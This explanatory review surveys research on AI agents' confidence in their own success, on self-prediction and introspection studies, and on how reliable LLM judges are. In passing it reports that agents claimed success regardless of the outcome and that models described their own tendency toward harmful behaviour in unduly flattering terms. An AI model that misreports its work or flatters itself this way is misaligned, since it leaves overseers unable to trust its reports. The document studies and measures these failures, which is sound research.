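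| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | Ordinary review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | Search for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Average confidence exceeds the success rate in every row, though the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro leave the size of the gap uncertain. The evidence that the models can tell their successes from their failures is much weaker. Only one interval, for Claude's search for bugs, lies wholly above 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance. All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than in an ordinary review of the patch, which is surprising because the reviewer had more information. But with so few tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

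Average confidence fell during the repairs, from 67% at the first check to 47% at the last for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. These drops were little help in predicting the result, since average confidence in successful and failed repairs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further on repairs that succeeded. The Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues had instead grown more confident as they worked, and the set-ups may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had another copy read the record with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion.

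Late forecasts can be much better than these. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models search the web for answers to hard research questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the last step. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their early confidence referred to one they later abandoned. On the best-known set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch. An agent with a candidate answer can also compare it with the clues in the question, whereas a reviewer of a patch has no equally direct check.

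### Recalibration and better discrimination

If a model is overconfident by a constant amount, anyone with a record of its results can correct its forecasts. Suppose a reviewer gives 20 patches a 90% chance of being correct and another 20 a 70% chance. Nine patches in the first group (45%) and five in the second (25%) are correct. Subtracting 45 points from every forecast makes the reviewer perfectly calibrated, lowering its ECE from 0.45 to zero. Its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts, stays at 0.61, and someone who accepts only the group with the higher forecasts still gets 11 incorrect patches out of 20.

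Subtraction can produce impossible values, such as a chance of −5%, so researchers often use Platt scaling, which fits the S-shaped curve σ to past results:

corrected probability = σ(a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the stated probability. In the example, a = 0.67 and b = −1.66 turn 90% into about 45% and 70% into about 25%. The curve also keeps the forecasts in the same order when a is positive. If the original forecasts carry almost no information, the fitted a is close to zero and every corrected forecast lands near the base rate, as uninformative as Model A's constant 60%.

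The search for bugs could have helped by lowering all forecasts equally or by lowering them more for bad patches. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence on correct and incorrect patches. GPT's confidence fell about equally, by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on incorrect ones. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews brought ECE down to 0.01 without extra reviewing, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on incorrect ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Those reviews may have found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

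Even after the search for bugs, all three models did worse than a forecaster who knew only their success rates would have done. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Giving each model's success rate as the forecast for every patch would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Discrimination can also improve while calibration worsens. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's forecasts from before and after the work, AUROC rose to 0.68, the best for that model, but ECE rose to 0.44, its worst. Claude's average forecast during the work fell from 37% at the second check to 17% at the third, moving from above its true success rate of 27% to below it, while its AUROC stayed at 0.52.

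Better discrimination requires information that changes the order of the forecasts. A detailed record of past results can do this by correcting forecasts more for some kinds of task than for others. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, store a model's past tasks with its stated confidence and the result. After a new task, their method finds the 50 past cases most similar in both task and confidence and calculates their success rate. It then shows the model these cases, asks for a new forecast, and averages that forecast with the success rate. A 90% forecast on a database task might become 40% while an 80% forecast on a web page task becomes 75%, reversing their order. On agent tasks, setting aside the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

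Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also use it to predict an agent's success. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the activity at the moments when an agent chose its actions. On interactive tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, their predictions beat methods based on the agent's visible output. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but the result suggests that an agent's stated confidence can leave out information present in the model's internal activity.

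### Forecasts by newer models

A forecast can be checked more closely when the agent attempts the same task many times. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models up to 32 attempts at each of 189 tasks in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The tasks came from TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Before attempting a task, each model saw only its description and gave five forecasts, which the researchers averaged.

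| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On a task that required adding login tokens to a network service, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded. All three models made lower forecasts on the harder collection, but their success rates fell more than their forecasts did.

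A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the terminal. In a separate comparison on TBLite, GLM-5.2's average score ranged from 73% to 84% across different software, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 25% to 43%. The forecast prompt did not say which software the model would use. GLM-5.2's average forecast on TBLite, about 86%, was close to its score with the most favorable software.

Overconfidence can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that kept predicting 73% success would have gone from very overconfident to slightly underconfident.

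In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked several recent models to grade their own work on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The grade is an estimate of the score on hidden tests, so it measures confidence in the quality of the work rather than the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their grades had little relation to their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, giving grades in the mid-90s to several programs that scored below 50%.

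Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. Its average score was 96.8%, which left little room to overestimate. On the source code of the programming language PHP, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but on forecasts of running time.

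The largest gap between forecast and actual success comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 from the main analysis, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was unclear. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Some of this gap arises because the model chose the problems by its own forecasts, which tends to include problems whose chances it overestimated and leave out those it underestimated.

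A mathematician with limited computing time would still have done better to follow the forecasts than to choose conjectures at random. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. The ranking is uncertain, however, because there were only nine successes.

Overconfidence was still common in 2026, including in frontier models, but it was no longer universal: Claude Opus 5 was an exception. The gap between forecast and actual success depends so heavily on the tasks that these studies cannot show whether it has narrowed since 2025.

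### Why agents expect to succeed

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reviewers become more confident because a finished patch looks plausible. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent began, a copy of the model estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. Another copy estimated 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed. This effect could explain why reviewers were no better at telling successes from failures than copies that had seen no patch. It cannot explain most of the overconfidence, because average forecasts were nearly as high before any patch existed, and Gemini's were higher before than after. The effect is also not simply a preference for a model's own work, since Gemini rated GPT's patches even higher than its own.

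Hidden tests are a more serious obstacle. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found tests that require details missing from the instructions, and instructions that leave out requirements the tests enforce. A reviewer may then be unable to tell a patch that will pass from one that will fail, but a model that knows such tests exist could still lower all its forecasts. In the contract experiment, the models learned their results after every accepted task and still expected to succeed more than half the time. Models are also overconfident when they can inspect the standard. On ProgramBench, an agent can run the original program and compare its behavior with the copy's. In mathematics, the rules of proof are public, yet Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance, then got stuck on inequalities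 it could not prove.

Training may be the underlying cause of agents' overconfidence. An agent rewarded for completing tasks is not penalized for being certain when it fails. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that used code to carry out business tasks and almost always reported success, whatever the outcome. Poor business decisions, unlike faulty code, usually produced no error messages. The paper suggests that training on programming had taught the agents to treat a task as finished once the code ran.

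*Blind Spots* offers a rough check on this idea, because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after further training on terminal tasks. The success rates and gaps in the table imply average forecasts on TBLite of about 80% for Qwen3.5-9B and 77% for Tmax-9B. In this case, the extra training raised the success rate by 13 points without making the model more confident, though it made the model little more cautious.

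Training that rewards accurate forecasts can improve them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at simulated tasks. The model stated its confidence at each step, and a Brier-type reward scored that number against the final result of the attempt. On online shopping tasks, the AUROC was 0.50 before training, 0.56 after training without a confidence reward, and between 0.82 and 0.88 after training with any of six confidence rewards. Part of such a gain can come from simple cues. On two other sets of tasks, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained model's confidence.

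Hathidara also trained the agent while it was acting, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Four versions of the reward lowered its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 and raised AUROC in the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize many of the tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

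## Whether a model predicts itself better than other models do

A model that correctly predicts that it will fail a task may be using information about its own weaknesses, or it may only be recognizing that the task is too hard for most models. In the second case, another model could predict the failure just as well. To tell these cases apart, researchers test for privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that another model with the same outside information could not have. They give the model and an outside predictor the same information, ask both to predict the model's results, and check which is more accurate.

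The comparison can mislead if one predictor is simply more skilled. Suppose a strong model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with its own results and 0.5 with a weaker model's results, while the weaker model manages 0.3 for both. The strong model predicts itself better than the weaker model predicts it, but it does just as well with a stranger, so it has shown no self-knowledge. A fairer measure uses all four numbers:

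self-advantage = average correlation with own results − average correlation with the other model's results

Here both averages are 0.4, so the self-advantage is zero.

### Training models to predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about replies they had not yet given. One question asked for the second letter of the reply the model would give if asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would have replied "Togo", the right answer was "o". Other questions asked whether a number it produced would be even, or whether it would choose the more profitable of two business policies. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

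Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Training each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on the same number of examples of the other's behavior. GPT-4o predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Measured by accuracy rather than correlation, the self-advantage averages almost 15 points. One model's greater skill cannot explain this, because each model predicted its own behavior better than the other did. The accuracy of the models predicting each other also leveled off as they received more examples, so additional examples would probably not have closed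 the gap.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the behavior of a model that had learned to predict itself by training it to imitate another model's replies to some questions. Its predictions shifted toward its new behavior even though they gave it no new examples of self-prediction. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized facts about its old behavior.

The models' ability to predict themselves was narrow. They did poorly when a prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. In an online discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of its authors agreed that it is easy to design experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

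Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by simulating itself, working out its reply internally and then reading off the property in question. Self-simulation would be of limited use for judging ability. A model that has wrongly learned that James Monroe was the third president could correctly predict that it will answer "Monroe" and still predict that the answer will be right. To predict its own score, it also has to judge whether its answer is true.

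### Objections and a stricter test

Song, Hu and Mahowald raise another objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Differences in training data may make each of two models better at predicting itself than the other model is, even if neither has any access to its own workings. A third model with nearly the same training as one of them might then predict that model just as well as it predicts itself. The outside predictors in *Looking Inward* came from different companies or generations, so the experiment does not fully rule out this explanation.

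*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection than Comşa and Shanahan's, which counts a model as introspecting if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. By Comşa and Shanahan's definition, a person who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer would be introspecting. Song and colleagues instead require a process that gives more reliable information about the model than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

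One experiment used sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The instructions influenced these judgments far more than the actual temperature did. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those told to write a factual one nearly always reported a low temperature.

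The researchers also had each model judge the temperature used for its own sentences and for other models' sentences, given only the prompt and the sentence. Models did no better on their own temperature than on another model's, and no better than chance on either. This is good evidence that they had no privileged access to the setting, but weak evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge. Software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so the network can only infer the setting from the words that result.

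A third group of experiments tests a model's access to its internal states more directly. Researchers add the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's processing and ask whether the model notices anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of the apparent success. Only developers can examine the internal activity of the models that are the most promising candidates for such access, so outsiders cannot determine whether those models have it.

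### Nine evaluations with outside controls

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way, or succeed, across many situations. These predictions are more useful to an evaluator than predictions of a reply's second letter, which an evaluator seldom needs. Eight of the nine evaluations concern behavior, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, lying under pressure, or breaking an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent. The ninth, Capability, measures accuracy on exam questions. The study had twelve entries, made up of six small and mid-size models entered once each and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) entered both with and without reasoning.

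Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting a model's measured rate in each condition of an evaluation, such as an exam subject. Some gave the model only a description of the situation. Others added its measured rates in other conditions, or the exact test items. Most methods had a control that asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has privileged access to its own tendencies, it should predict more accurately when the question is about itself.

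The score was the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because luck affects the measurements. With 20 questions per subject, for example, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about 9 points above or below that. Blandfort and Pawar therefore simulated repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, and left out cases where the measurements were too noisy or hardly varied. They chose their prompts and settings on one part of the data, wrote down the results they expected, and then scored the rest once.

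When models were given only a description, their forecasts about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured rates. Seeing their own past results raised this to 0.19, and seeing the exact items raised it to 0.24. When models saw the same items but were asked about AI agents in general, their answers did about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' answers about themselves did better, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar also compared the answers each model gave after seeing the items with every model's results. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own results and 0.25 with those of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

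A model's past results were no more useful to the model itself than to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not being tested, read the same results and made better forecasts than the tested models did, with a correlation of 0.28. Because Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be a better forecaster, Blandfort and Pawar also had the six smaller models read one another's results. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own results and 0.25 when it read another's.

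Item-based answers contained a little information that other models' measured behavior did not, mainly about demographic bias and giving in to objections. This could reflect self-knowledge or a careful reading of the items. Frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models, but the study was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

Asking models about themselves consistently made their forecasts more flattering but not more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly report a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants.

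### Predicting exam scores by subject

The capability experiment comes closest to directly comparing self-report, peer-model judgment and external testing on a question of ability. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, 23 of which Blandfort and Pawar kept for the final test. The measured score in each subject is the ground truth, and the table gives the average correlation with it.

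| Source | Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Description of the subject | 0.06 |
| Self-report | Choice between two subjects at a time | 0.29 |
| Self-report | The model's scores in other subjects | 0.10 |
| Self-report | The exam questions | 0.43 |
| Question about AI agents in general | Description of the subject | 0.10 |
| Question about AI agents in general | The exam questions | 0.40 |
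| Forecast by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model's scores in other subjects | 0.19 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | The exam questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured scores, averaged | Test results in the same subject | 0.83 |

The figure of 0.62 does not show that any single model could predict another better than that model predicted itself, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their individual errors. In a one-to-one comparison, models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.43 with their own scores and 0.40 with other models' scores. With 23 subjects, that gap is too small to mean much. Seeing the questions improved predictions far more than being the model whose scores were predicted.

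Blandfort and Pawar also asked the six smaller models to forecast one another's scores by name. When the models had only a description of each subject, the average correlation was 0.16 for forecasts of their own scores and 0.15 for forecasts of another model's. Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts of its own scores had a correlation of 0.07, while the other five models' forecasts of its scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.50.

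When the models could see the exam questions, they predicted their own scores better than a named peer's, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.21 between forecast and score. This result comes from the data the researchers had used to choose their settings, and most of the advantage disappeared in the final test. In the same earlier data, forecasts about a peer fitted the forecasting model's own scores better than the peer's, at 0.28 against 0.21. A model that reads a question probably starts to work it out, and its own difficulty with the question then affects its forecast about any model. An evaluator who asks one model how another will do may therefore get a forecast that is partly about the first.

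Other models' measured scores predicted so well because models largely find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation between subjects is specific to one model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the other models' average scores, and c is the noise ceiling. The squared ratio is the share of reliable variation that the other models' scores account for. For Capability, the model-specific share was about 4%. With r at 0.83, a share of 4% corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.85. The true share may be somewhat higher, because every model answered the same 20 questions in each subject. An unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and the formula counts this as agreement between models although the ceiling treats it as luck.

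Even a model that knew all its own peculiarities could therefore have predicted its own performance only slightly better than its peers' test results did. This makes Capability a weak test of privileged access. The airline evaluation left much more room for self-knowledge to help, since about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Self-report still had a correlation of only 0.01 when the model saw a description and 0.11 when it saw the test items. That result is limited too, because it comes from seven conditions per model and the items showed only the start of a long conversation.

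The exam results do show that the models also lacked much general knowledge of which questions are difficult for AI models. That knowledge would have been enough for a high score, since almost all of the variation was common to the models, but their forecasts scored 0.43, about half the ceiling.

The test results of existing models may therefore be an evaluator's best guide to a new model's strong and weak subjects. This works only where tests exist, and it would work less well for a model with an unusual design or training.

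### Judging the overall level

Like AUROC, a correlation across subjects stays the same if every forecast drops by the same amount, so it cannot show whether a model rates itself too high or too low overall. Similarly, peers' test results can indicate which subjects will be hard for a new model, but not how much better it is than older models.

Blandfort and Pawar separately measured whether models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high or too low. On average, models underestimated their accuracy by 8 points when they saw only a description of each subject, and overestimated it by 7 points when they saw the questions. In both cases they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general, by 7 points with only the descriptions and by 2 points with the questions.

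In a quick experiment, Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) asked recent models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of general ability. The models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave themselves about the same score. Without the instructions that normally tell them their names, models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version.

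Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but they hardly revised their estimates. Most of the revisions they did make came from working out when their training data ended and assuming they must be a model released after that date, rather than from learning from their own performance.

He suggests that models' views of themselves depend more on what their training data says about earlier models than on their own behavior, even after extensive training on very hard tasks. This fits the general picture of AI assistants that Blandfort and Pawar found. Part of the error may also come from the scale. A model that has read only about older models' index scores may not know what score a stronger model would receive, even if it has a fair idea of which tasks it can do.

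These low estimates are compatible with the overconfidence on particular tasks that Barkan and colleagues found. Suppose a new model completes 40% of a set of repairs, and older models completed 20%. If the new model rates itself no better than the older ones but estimates that they completed 60%, it will give itself a 60% chance of completing each repair. It then underrates itself relative to the older models while overestimating its own success rate by 20 percentage points.

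The two questions also draw on different evidence. A model asked about its general level can draw on little except text about other models. A model shown a particular task can come up with a plausible approach but may overlook ways that approach could fail. The shift from underestimating to overestimating exam scores once the questions were visible is consistent with this explanation. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a model's forecasts for particular tasks by checking whether it underestimates its abilities in general.

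### Training on a model's own record

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it to them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of questions about a model's own behavior. One kind asks how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Others ask whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, or how often its replies would have a certain feature. An answer counts as correct if it matches what the model does, whether the model reached it through internal access or general knowledge of how models behave.

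Zeng and colleagues make the scores comparable by subtracting what a guesser would earn by knowing only the overall distribution of the model's behavior. If edits to the prompt change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but earns a skill score of zero. By this measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect. In one case, a misleading sentence in a school math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the sentence would make no difference.

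Another error shows how a model can rely on general knowledge instead of self-knowledge when predicting its own behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned that most programmers would use one of a list of built-in functions to find a maximum. It therefore gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming task would call one of them, but only one of its five solutions did.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models to answer such questions accurately. Average skill rose in all three model families, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. They also compared how well the trained models predicted themselves and one another. In one comparison, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. But Qwen and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each had some advantage in predicting how often an edit would change their own answers. Across the comparisons,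 a predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

This kind of training can also change the behavior the model is learning to predict, as it did when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on bare labels. Zeng and colleagues mostly used labels from before training but scored the trained models on their new behavior. Refreshing the labels during training made no significant difference, probably because the training changed the models only slightly.

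Blandfort and Pawar saw larger changes when they trained models to predict their own tendency to say yes regardless of the question. The training shifted this tendency by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 5 in Gemma 4 31B. Training can also make a model more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 after training. But the correlation between Llama's behavior and the average behavior of other models also rose, by 0.13, and predicting Llama from that average requires no self-knowledge. More than half of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the change in Llama's behavior.

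Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting features of single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates across evaluations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest this may be because a model produces a single reply in one computation, so training can teach it to report information already present there. A success rate across many tasks isn't present in any one computation, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact for each kind of task. None of the kinds of training they tried consistently improved forecasts of exam scores.

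## Model judges compared with experts and known answers

A model that grades finished work has more evidence than one that forecasts another model's success, because it can read the answer. It may still accept a wrong answer that sounds right, so researchers compare model judges with human experts and with known answers. The agreement they find ranges from nearly perfect to almost none.

### Forms of grading

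In single grading, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same request or declares a tie. Some judges tend to pick the answer shown first, or the one shown second, so researchers often repeat the comparison with the order reversed and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Evaluators can make the judge's task easier by supplying a rubric that lists what a good answer contains or explains what each mark means. They can also supply a reference answer that they take to be correct, so that the judge only has to compare two texts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a version that prompts the judge twice, swapping the order of the reference and the new answer. The judge gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match each time. The final score is the sum divided by 8, so a 4 and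 a 2 give 0.75.

When a program can check most answers, a model judge may be used only for the rest. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first checks whether a search agent's answer exactly matches one on a list of accepted answers. GPT-5.6 Luna reviews only the answers that don't match and decides whether they are correct but worded differently.

### Agreement beyond chance

The use of model judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared them with people on chat questions. Strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, a result that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) still cites in support of the method. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time in a test of position bias, or 77.5%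 with worked examples in the prompt. It misgraded basic math problems that it could solve, often repeating the error in the answer it was grading. To reduce these grading errors, they had the judge solve each problem before seeing the answers and then use its own solution as the reference.

A judge can reach a high percentage of agreement by luck. Suppose a judge and an expert each accept about 82% of the answers they grade. Even if both accepted answers at random, they would agree on about 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or 70%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

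kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The same rate of raw agreement is stronger evidence when verdicts are evenly split, because less agreement is expected by chance. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers by comparing each with a correct and an incorrect answer. It agreed with one human rater on 86.0% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.73, which implies chance agreement of about 48%.

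Kappa does not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) breaks down the results of a judge that compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, with both accepting 61.2% and both rejecting 27.1%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. These figures give a kappa of 0.74. Nearly all the judge's errors were rejections of correct answers, often because the answers were not specific enough, so it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% according to the humans.

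### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench, from the 2023 study, contains human preferences between chat answers. JudgeBench pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. The table shows eight of the judges. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer in one position is from one half.

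| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
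| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa for every judge. Chance can explain only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, because a verdict can be a win for either answer or a tie. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the 0.5 they found. Much of the gap probably comes from disagreements about ties, because their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

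The ranking of the judges depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can agree with people about which chat answer is better and still miss an error in a proof.

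Repeating a judgment does not reveal a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but it picked the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time. A judge that always chose the first answer would give perfectly repeatable but useless verdicts. Length mattered much less than position. Earlier studies had found that judges favored longer answers, but here the difference in length had a correlation of at most about 0.01 with the verdict for every judge. That result comes from a single prompt format, and Norman and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so the same judges might behave differently in normal use.

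### Rubrics and reference answers

Model judges came much closer to an expert in a study of computer break-ins. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents disk copies from ten hacked computers and asked them to report what had happened and plan the repairs. Security experts had written 280 checkpoints, each with a criterion and supporting evidence. For each checkpoint, a judge gave up to 3 points for detecting the problem and up to 2 for the planned repair. The final score was the average across three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

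A security expert then graded 60 of the checkpoints in ten runs each, without seeing the judges' marks. Because these marks differ by degree, Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference in marks ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

The result was 0.94. The judges' marks differed from the expert's by only 0.15 points on average, and the judges were slightly stricter. The 0.94 is not directly comparable with the kappas on MT-Bench, because squaring the differences gives a one-point difference little weight. Each pair of judges gave the same mark on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints. The expert and the judges used the same checkpoints, so the study shows that models can apply a detailed rubric much as an expert does, but it does not test whether the rubric covers everything that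 matters in a good investigation.

With the checkpoints, the judges did not have to find the evidence, which was the hard part of the work. As an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned only 55% of the detection points and 32% of the planning points. When it used the checkpoints as a judge, its marks had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with those of the other two judges.

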